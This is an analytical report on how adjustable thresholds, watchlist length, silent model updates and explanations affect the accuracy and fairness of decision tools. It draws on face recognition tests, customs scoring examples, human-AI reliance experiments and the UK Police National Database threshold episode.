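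Two tools can use the same scale from 0 to 1 differently. POST reports a test of one police tool in which the false positive figure for Black women was 9.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.8. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent or less across all volunteers with NEC's tool at a threshold of 0.60. The tests may differ in other ways, but a tender that required "a threshold of at least 0.8" would not guarantee any particular error rate.

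Buyers can instead fix the false alarm rate they will accept and compare detection rates at that level. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots each algorithm's false match rate against its threshold so that a deployer can do this. Comparing error rates on the same data also works. On the recordings from London and Cardiff, NEC's tool set at 0.60 and Corsight's set at 55 both detected 89 per cent of volunteers on the watchlist, with false alarm rates of 0.30 and 0.17 per cent respectively. NEC's tool raised 12 false alarms and Corsight's raised 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

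The same caution applies to two versions of one tool, because a score of 70 may cover more shipments after retraining than before.

### The length of a watchlist

A face recognition tool compares each passer-by with every entry on its watchlist, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f

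where f is the chance that a single comparison produces a false match and N is the number of entries. The approximation holds when N × f is small. If f is 1 in 10 million, a list of 1,000 gives a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. In a crowd of 30,000, about the number of people passing in one day at the London deployments, that makes 3 false alarms. A list of 10,000 makes 30.

Intelligence staff who add names to the list may therefore change the tool's errors more than a supervisor who moves the threshold. Police guidance in England and Wales suggests a false alarm rate below 1 in 1,000. NPL expects Corsight's tool, at a threshold of 50, to meet this for Black women, the group with the highest false alarm rate, if the list has 1,800 entries but not if it has 18,000. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 would roughly offset a tenfold increase in the list's length, but it would lower the detection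 rate from 91.7 to 86.7 per cent.

Who is on the list also matters. If a tool confuses young men mainly with other young men, adding 5,000 young men to the list will increase false alarms mostly for that group.

NPL calculated its figures for shorter lists by dividing the results for the long one. According to NIST, most search algorithms scale this way, but a significant minority don't. Some adjust their scores so that the length of the list doesn't affect the false alarm rate. A buyer should ask for a test with a list as long as the one it expects to have in three years.

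### Weights and instructions

On the points card from the customs example, a new shipper whose goods come through a third port gets five points, just enough for an inspection. If an analyst cuts the route from three points to two, that shipper gets four and no longer raises an alert unless the shipment also has a low declared value. If 800 of last month's 1,000 alerts were triggered by those two factors alone, the one-point change would have removed 80 per cent of them.

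The service can't test every combination of weights, because six weights with five possible values each give 15,625 versions of the tool, even with the threshold fixed. The service can run last year's shipments through new weights before adopting them, and compare the alerts with the inspection results. But officers inspected mainly the shipments that the old weights flagged, so the records will contain few results for shipments that only the new weights would flag. Inspecting some shipments at random would provide those missing results.

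Instructions to a language model are even harder to test because they have no scale. A tester who measures errors at thresholds of 55 and 70 can make a fair guess about 62, but no wording lies halfway between two others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that small changes to a prompt can change the format of a model's output and break the software that reads it. Suppose an administrator adds "be brief" to the customs assistant's instructions. If the assistant then leaves out the line that begins "Recommendation:", the software may release the shipment because it finds no instruction to inspect it. The service should treat each new wording as a new version of the tool and run its fixed test cases before officers use it.

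### Updates that leave every setting alone

A vendor can also change the tool without changing anything on the buyer's settings screen. This is most likely when the product calls a language model on another company's server. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o served as the evaluator. The researchers ran the same protocol eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using a version of the model with a fixed date in its name. The effect they were studying was large in May and exactly zero in all eight June runs. They conclude that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. They checked the protocol and the model's address, but a fault in the surrounding software could perhaps also have produced the zeros. They present this as a single documented case and do not claim that it generalizes.

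*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports smaller changes from a manual test of several Claude models. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a security test the next, which the paper interprets as a sign of an unannounced change to the model. A language model's output can vary between runs without any update, so a single failure is weak evidence of one. The differences between named versions were clearer. One model wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Overall correctness scores can hide such faults, which may still cause a buyer's software to fail.

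A buyer can ask the vendor to pin the version, meaning that the product keeps calling the same one until the buyer agrees to a change. The GPT-4o case suggests that a pinned name may not be enough, so the buyer should also keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it on a schedule. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of drift:

D = test cases whose outcome changed / all test cases

If 60 of 2,000 test shipments get a different outcome from version 4.2 than from version 4.1, D is 3 per cent. The total number of alerts might stay the same, because 30 new alerts would offset 30 lost ones. Someone has to look at the 60 cases, because a changed outcome can be an improvement or, if the tool is a language model, ordinary variation between runs. D also does not count changes in content that leave the outcome the same, such as when the assistant still recommends inspection but gives a false reason.

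The buyer should run the whole set, even though testing only the cases most likely to go wrong would take less work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign identifies those cases across updates.

Refusing all updates also has a disadvantage, since some updates make the software more accurate. Earlier versions of NEC's software detected about 72 per cent of people on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Mansfield reports that the later version detected 89 per cent with a watchlist of 10,000, and that its false alarm rate was 0.017 per cent. The tests took place at different deployments, but the improvement is too large for a police force to ignore.

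### Is an adjustable tool worth having?

A performance figure applies to the settings, model version and population tested, so buyers need evidence from across the range of any adjustable setting. Performance also varies with conditions on the day. At a single threshold, Corsight's detection rate ranged from 84 to 93 per cent across five days of recordings.

The case for adjustability is still strong because ports differ in their traffic and in how much harm a miss does, so a threshold that suits one may be wrong for another. Changing a threshold takes minutes and needs no retraining. Adjustment can also help when conditions change. During the 2022 recordings, extreme heat disabled the cameras in Cardiff, and the replacement captured smaller faces at worse angles. The tool recognised fewer volunteers until Mansfield's team reran the video with looser face-detection settings, which restored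 the earlier accuracy. The team could tell that the change had worked because it knew which volunteers had walked past. A police force that made the same change with an unknown crowd would have seen more alerts without knowing how many were right.

Looser settings for the London recordings raised overall detection from 85 to 89 per cent and the false alarm rate from 0.25 to 0.30 per cent, while the threshold stayed at 0.60. A log of the threshold alone would not have shown the change.

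The most serious risk comes from ordinary work pressure. Suppose the customs tool runs at 55 and the inspection bay is full. The supervisor raises the threshold to 70, and alerts fall by 79 per cent. The share of alerts that are right rises from 1.6 to 5.7 per cent, so the monthly report looks better. Missed contraband shipments double from 20 to 40, but the report can't show this because nobody opened those containers. Since every figure the supervisor sees has improved, they could easily go on to raise the threshold to 80 in good faith.

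A locked threshold goes out of date as the traffic, the watchlist or the model changes. A sensible compromise is to let staff move a setting only within a range that the buyer has tested at several points, with separate results for each group. The size of the test limits how finely the buyer can divide that range. With 100 known contraband shipments, a measured detection rate of 80 per cent is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the test is precise enough to distinguish 55 from 70 but not 68 from 70.

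The service can also use a manageable number of random inspections to estimate how much contraband the higher threshold lets through. These inspections should focus on shipments that score just below the threshold, because contraband is more common there than among unflagged shipments as a whole, where random inspections would find almost nothing. If officers open a random 400 of the 4,016 shipments that score from 55 to 69 each month, they should find contraband in about two, which gives the service about 24 finds a year on which to base its estimate.

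## What experiments show about explanations, control and trust

A tool's measured error rates will hold at the port only if officers act on its output as the test assumed. An officer may release a container that the tool was right to flag, or open a harmless one because the reason on the screen sounded convincing. Researchers have run controlled experiments on whether explanations and the power to change a tool's output improve such decisions. Explanations have mostly failed to help people catch a tool's mistakes. Being able to change the output makes people more willing to use a tool, but the effect on accuracy depends on what they would have done otherwise.

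### Measuring reliance

People rely on a tool well if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose the customs service gives officers 200 old files whose contents it knows. The tool's recommendation is right for 160 of them and wrong for 40. Half of the officers see explanations and half do not, with these invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
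|---|---|---|
| Officers follow a right recommendation | 128 of 160 (80%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Officers overrule a wrong recommendation | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Officers agree with the tool | 144 of 200 (72%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| Officers decide correctly | 152 of 200 (76%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |

A vendor could truthfully report that explanations improved accuracy, but they did so only because the tool was usually right. The explanations made officers agree with the tool more often whether or not it was right. Officers who saw them followed 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations, while those who didn't see them followed 16. If the tool were right for 70 per cent of the files instead of 80, and officers followed right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, explanations would lower accuracy from 74 to 72 per cent.

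Researchers who work with numerical estimates often use a measure called weight of advice:

weight = |second estimate − first estimate| / |tool's estimate − first estimate|

An officer estimates a 10 per cent chance that a container holds contraband, sees the tool's estimate of 50 per cent, and revises hers to 40. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.75. This weight measures how much the advice influenced her. It would be the same whether or not the container held contraband, so a buyer still needs to know whether the advice was right.

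Questionnaires about trust are less direct evidence of whether explanations help people. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations for doctors, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heat maps high ratings for trust and understandability. It also describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual explanations above LIME and another method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Neither set of ratings shows whether the participants would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

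### Readable models and large mistakes

Interpretable models avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations, but staff still have to make good use of what they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people do so in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's whole formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two inputs or eight. For ordinary apartments, the predictions were identical in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

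The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-input formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

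The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. The effect was weaker for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where people departed from the formula's price by similar amounts whether or not they could see the formula.

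Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In a fourth experiment, with 800 participants, they showed half of them a message saying that the apartment was unusual. The message improved estimates and essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less.

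Interpretable models can still be useful despite this result. The researchers could construct an apartment that the model would misprice because they could read the formula and see how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. A customs analyst could examine the points card in the same way before the purchase, looking for shipments it would score absurdly. The officer at the desk has a different task and perhaps a minute to do it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them. A buyer could then insist on a readable model without putting all of it on every screen.

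The experiment also found that the people who were best at predicting the model were no better at catching its mistakes. A buyer therefore cannot conclude from the prediction test for written reasons that users will notice when the model is wrong.

### Explanations beside a recommendation

Most decision tools show a recommendation and then a reason for it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this arrangement in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 crowd workers on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In many earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores.

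On the beer reviews, unassisted participants were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation, in which LIME picked out the words that had most influenced the AI, reached 88 per cent. That difference was not significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

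On the beer reviews and the logic questions, those averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could see those mistakes for themselves, and so learned to rely on the AI less.

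Better explanations did not solve the problem. For some groups, one of the researchers wrote the explanations by hand or picked out the most convincing phrases. On the logic questions, 63 per cent of participants who saw one form of these expert explanations rated the AI's help as useful, against 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy was practically the same (p = 0.87). A buyer who chose between the two versions by satisfaction survey would pick the one with explanations and get no more correct answers from it.

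The logic explanations were one or two sentences of ordinary prose, so they are the closest match here to the notes a language model writes for an officer. The newer experiments on language models' reasons, such as Hong and Roth's, measured whether readers could predict the model's answers. Bansal and colleagues warn that such tasks can be misleading about how well people decide with the tool's help.

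The medical imaging review reports a smaller study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Because the heat map always came last, that gain could also partly reflect the surgeons having already seen the scans.

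*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes doctors agree with the advice more often, even a false explanation, will raise their accuracy. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice could impair performance. A buyer who receives a study like this from a vendor should first ask how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

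Wrong advice can mislead people even without an explanation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments. An explanation is useful as a safeguard only if it counteracts this effect, but in two of Bansal and colleagues' three tasks, explanations increased it.

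Giving users a bad explanation can show whether they read explanations critically. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the reasons for a recommended insulin dose, so that the inputs no longer matched their contributions, and gave the result to clinicians in ten cases without telling them about the change. The study's benefit score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A buyer who copies the method should report the two separately, because an officer who becomes more confident in a wrong decision has not benefited. The service should run such a test only on old files, where a false reason can't lead to a real search.

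### People and tools together

If a vendor claims that officers perform better with the tool than without it, the claim is probably true on average, but it doesn't show that officers with the tool outperform the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

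| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

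The effect of combining people with AI did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations, or between those that did and did not show people the AI's confidence. This is weaker evidence against explanations than a single large trial would provide, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and tools. The results varied greatly, and the researchers had too few studies to check whether explanations help in some combinations of task and tool. They still suggest that the field spend less effort on explanations and more on working out which parts of a task to give to the person.

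The right baseline depends on why the officer is there. If the law requires a person to decide, the service can't run the tool alone, so the fair comparison is between officers with the tool and officers without it. If the service keeps officers because it expects them to catch the tool's mistakes, it should check that they do. To tell whether its case resembles the birds or the hotel reviews, the service needs to measure its officers and the tool separately.

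### Who chooses a tool they can change

Besides offering explanations, another way to win over staff who distrust a tool is to let them change what it produces. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how American high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants learned that a statistical model was wrong by 17.5 points on average. Before making 20 predictions for money, most of them had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The researchers varied how far participants could alter the model's forecasts if they chose it.

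In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They also tested whether seeing the model's workings made a difference.

| Experiment | What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
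| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 points | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 points | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 points | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 2 points | 68% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, online | Nothing | 51% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 50 bicycles | 74% |

The amount of control hardly mattered. People who could move a forecast by only 2 points were almost as willing to use the model as people who could move it by 10, and on average they moved it by less than 2. The preference also extends to human forecasts. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered another person's forecasts instead of a model's, the ability to adjust them raised acceptance from 21 to 41 per cent.

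Seeing how the model worked had much less effect. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, 64 per cent of participants who saw graphs explaining the model chose it, against 60 per cent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles against 116, but that difference wasn't significant. The researchers calculated that they would need about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. The experiment rules out a large benefit from the graphs but not a small one. The researchers also showed the graphs only once, before the task began, and did not check whether anyone had studied them.

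### Willingness and accuracy

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two experiments, people who could adjust the model also made better predictions, because more of them used it and it usually predicted better than they did. Their adjustments didn't improve on the model's predictions.

A third experiment, with 818 participants, separated the two effects by assigning people to a method for the first ten predictions. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts were the most accurate, and those who could change them freely were significantly less accurate. Those who could change them by at most 10 points fell in between, with accuracy close to the model's. They were as satisfied as the people with complete freedom, and both groups were more satisfied than those who could change nothing.

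Everyone then chose a method for ten more predictions. The average error was 17.9 points for people who chose limited changes, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who changed it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. Because people chose their own method, these differences may partly reflect who chose each one. But people who were offered limited changes also did better overall than those who were offered unlimited changes.

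The groups ranked differently in the bicycle experiment. Average errors were 128 for people who could not change the model's predictions, 110 for those who could make limited changes and 100 for those who could change them freely, although the last two did not differ significantly. Everyone in the last group saw the model's predictions, whereas people in the other groups who chose not to use the model never saw them, which probably explains much of the last group's advantage. The model's own average error was about 80, so the typical participant would still have done better by copying it. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions.

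In another experiment, giving people control made decisions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, let 292 people choose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. Participants preferred the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and being able to monitor and adjust its recommendation raised that preference by 7 percentage points. Yet they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate, when their intervention could have helped most.

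These results are easier to reconcile when we consider what people would do if they couldn't adjust the tool. Letting them adjust it improves their decisions if they would otherwise reject it and rely on their own weaker judgment, but tends to make their decisions worse if they would otherwise follow a tool that is better than they are. A doctor who is free to ignore a piece of software fits the first case, while a customs service that has made the tool part of its procedure is closer to the second. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that large changes may help when people have important information that the model lacks. A customs officer who has just spoken to the driver may well have such information.

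### Overrides are not settings

In all these experiments, people overrode individual outputs rather than changing a setting, so the results don't show that staff accept a tool more readily when a supervisor can move its threshold.

The nearest evidence on settings comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023). The study compares outcome control, the power to change a prediction that Dietvorst and colleagues had tested, with process control, a say in how the model is built. For process control, people on two online platforms could choose which algorithm to train or which inputs it should use. Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the result, but changing the inputs did not. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them one. The study only partly confirmed the earlier findings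 on outcome control, and its abstract highlights difficulties in reproducing them.

A threshold fits neither category, and the officers who use the tool usually don't choose the threshold, so they may not feel more in control. A buyer should therefore justify an adjustable threshold by its measurable effects on errors and workload, not by a promise that staff will trust the tool more.

### Remedies and their costs

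Making people decide before they see the tool's answer can help keep their judgment independent. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, with 999 participants, gives this some support. Everyone priced all 12 apartments before hearing about the model. This time, people who saw the formula were as good at correcting its large mistakes as people who did not, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms. But this result comes from comparing separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups within one experiment, so some other change in the procedure could explain it.

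Deciding first also takes time. If an officer needs two extra minutes per alert, the 1,059 alerts at a threshold of 70 add 35 hours of work a month, and the 5,075 alerts at 55 add 169 hours. A more basic problem is that an officer who receives only flagged shipments already knows what the tool recommends. To get her independent judgment, the service would have to mix in unflagged shipments and not tell her which ones were flagged. It could combine this with its random inspections.

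A warning about unusual cases worked well in the fourth apartment experiment and takes only a moment to read. But the researchers wrote that warning themselves, for two apartments they knew were unusual. A real tool would need a second model to recognise unusual shipments, and that model would raise false alarms. If a third of all shipments carried the warning, officers would soon stop reading it.

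Showing the tool's uncertainty takes little work, and participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did well with it. But every recommendation they saw came with a confidence figure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the figure's effect. The figure also has to be accurate. The AI's raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, and the researchers corrected them before showing them to participants. The customs vendor's 12 per cent figure would have needed the same correction.

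Bansal and colleagues also tested a screen that highlighted evidence for both the AI's answer and the alternative when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Once they doubted the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves. For the same reason, a customs screen that listed the points in favour of releasing a container would help only officers who could weigh them.

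Training staff on a tool's known errors could lead them to stop using it even when it is right. Dietvorst and colleagues describe their own earlier research, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even when they had watched the algorithm do better. A training course that covered only the tool's worst failures could easily produce this reaction. It would be safer to mix failures with successes in realistic proportions, and to teach officers which kinds of shipment the tool gets wrong. The service can learn this from its acceptance test and later from inspection results.

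Limiting how far people could depart from the tool had the best results in Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment. That limit is hard to apply to a decision with only two options, such as whether to inspect a container, because the officer can't adjust the answer by up to 10 per cent. A cap on the number of overrides would be closer to the version in which people could change 10 of 20 forecasts, but it would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act for a high-risk system in the EU. A service could instead ask for a written reason for each override, which takes the officer time but leaves her free to act.

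Vaccaro and colleagues consider dividing the work the most promising remedy, with the tool doing only the parts it clearly does better than people. They found only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance. The average effect was positive, at 0.22, but could have been due to chance. In customs, the tool might rank the shipments while officers alone judge whether the papers are genuine.

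### From crowd workers to customs officers

The largest of these experiments tested crowd workers, not customs officers, police or security screeners. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Professionals know more about the task and may catch mistakes that others would miss, but they may also be too sure of themselves. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), experienced forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the benefit of combining people and AI did not differ significantly between types of participant.

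The tasks were also short. Bansal and colleagues' review tasks took 13 minutes on average and the bicycle experiment about 21. An officer who works with the same tool for months, often under time pressure, may come to follow it without thinking or to ignore it, and a single session would not show either habit.

Most of the tools tested were simple or are now old. The apartment model was a linear formula, Bansal and colleagues used a language model from 2019, and the meta-analysis includes no studies after mid-2023. A current assistant can write a fluent and specific reason for any recommendation, right or wrong. The older experiments can't show whether this would make over-reliance worse or whether a better note would help officers find something they can check in the file.

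The most important difference is probably how often the AI is wrong. In the review tasks, it was wrong on 16 per cent of the examples. In customs, at a threshold of 70, 94 per cent of the alerts are wrong (999 of 1,059). If explanations changed officers' behaviour as in the invented test of 200 files, officers would act on 10 percentage points more of the right alerts and 30 points more of the wrong ones. This would produce 6 more finds among the 60 right alerts, and about 300 more needless inspections.

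Whether that is a good result depends on the costs. If a needless inspection costs €300 and a miss costs €30,000, the service would spend €90,000 to avoid €180,000 of harm. If a miss cost €10,000, the change would cost more than it saved. The behaviour might also not carry over to real inspections, since officers who find nothing in 17 containers out of 18 will probably become harder to persuade. A buyer cannot learn the size of this effect from an experiment with balanced cases.

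### What a buyer can infer

A buyer can reasonably refuse to count an explanation screen as a safeguard against the tool's errors until someone shows that it protects against them. The evidence for this is fairly consistent across crowd workers and neurosurgeons, and across explanations in the form of formulas, highlighted words, heat maps and short written reasons. This evidence covers only that use of explanations, and shippers and analysts may still need them for other purposes.

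When a vendor cites a study of its own users, the buyer should ask for separate results for cases where the tool's recommendation was right and cases where it was wrong, and for the accuracy of the users alone and the tool alone. Figures for trust, satisfaction or uptake can help predict whether staff will use the product, but they can't replace these results.

A pilot with the buyer's own staff is better evidence than any of the published experiments, because it tests the buyer's officers, screen, mix of traffic and time per alert together. It can also show whether the officers have information that the tool lacks, and so whether their overrides are likely to help. Officers who know that someone is checking their decisions may take more care than they would on an ordinary night shift, so a pilot may overstate how well they catch the tool's mistakes. If they miss those mistakes even during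 the pilot, the service has little reason to expect them to do better later.

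## What deployed systems show about settings and accountability

After a pilot ends, managers and staff can keep changing a tool's settings, usually with fewer people watching. Public records cover four kinds of system: the face search on the UK's Police National Database, live face recognition on British streets, weapons scanners in American schools and a sepsis alert in American hospitals. In each case somebody chose a threshold or sensitivity setting, and most of the people affected by the system's errors had no say in it.

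### The Police National Database

The database pools records from UK police forces, including about 19 million photos of people in custody. Investigators search it with a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Software from Cognitec compares the picture with the custody photos and lists those that score above a threshold. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer reviews any match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a short account of an independent test of the software, reports around 25,000 searches a month. It stresses that police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

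The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the software and upgraded it in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the ministry's own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The following winter, the ministry commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL).

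The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test. The laboratory took photos of the 401 volunteers from its tests of live systems and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. In 3,513 searches, the collection included another photo of the volunteer, and the software ranked it first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the collection had no other photo of the volunteer, so every face the software returned was a false match. The false alarm rate in the table is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

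| Threshold | Detection rate, all | False alarm rate, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

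Asian volunteers also had high rates, at 4.0 per cent for a threshold of 0.80 and 43.7 per cent for 0.70. The rate also varied by age. At 0.80, it was 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 or over.

Press reports said that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women, which is consistent with the figures at the 0.80 setting. At 0.70, false matches were less than five times as common for Black women, but the gap between the two rates grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. Judging fairness by the ratio alone would therefore favour 0.70, even though most searches at that setting for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the detection rate ranged from 83.0 per cent for Black men to 99.0 per cent for Asian men.

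A false match in this kind of search harms someone whose custody photo is in the database and who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the picture. The two usually belong to the same group, so who is falsely matched also depends on whose pictures the police submit. NPL estimated who would come top of the list at a threshold of 0.70 if those pictures showed the same mix of people as the police arrest. The shares of arrests below come from the arrest counts NPL used.

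| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Asian men would make up 7 per cent of the people searched for but 27 per cent of those wrongly placed at the top of the list. The real shares would differ because the test collection, unlike the real database, contained equal numbers from each of the six groups.

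The real database also holds about 100 times as many photos as the test collection. If false matches increase in proportion, as they do for most algorithms, the overall false alarm rate of 0.2 per cent at 0.85 would become nearly 20 per cent. The volunteers' photos were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but a picture from a shop camera may be much worse.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

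According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that NPL had found the bias. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered the threshold raised to a level at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed that decision the following month.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reviewed these events in a report published in November 2026. According to Biometric Update's summary, *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the NPCC told chief constables about the changes in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month, after police gave operational feedback. The two accounts differ slightly on the dates, but both suggest the stricter setting lasted only a few weeks.

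According to NPCC documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The change significantly reduced the bias, according to the documents, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The NPCC's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the council had gone back to the original threshold "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

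This reason is serious because a missed match can leave a violent offender free, and the next victim may belong to any group. But the fall from 56 to 14 per cent was in searches that returned any face, right or wrong. On the volunteers' photos, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 removed all the false matches and lost less than 8 per cent of the true ones. If the same was true of police pictures, most of the lost leads were wrong. Blurred pictures produce lower scores, however, so police probably lost a larger share of correct matches. They could have estimated that loss by running pictures from solved cases at both thresholds.

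They could also have considered a value in between, such as 0.85, at which the software still found 97.4 per cent of the volunteers and no group's false alarm rate exceeded 1.2 per cent. The accounts of the episode mention only an increase and a return to the original setting.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and is unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. The campaign group Liberty objected that police had continued to roll out a system they knew was biased. The disagreement depends partly on how many of the lost leads were correct and how many of the false leads reached an innocent person, and the NPCC assumed an answer to both when it made its decision.

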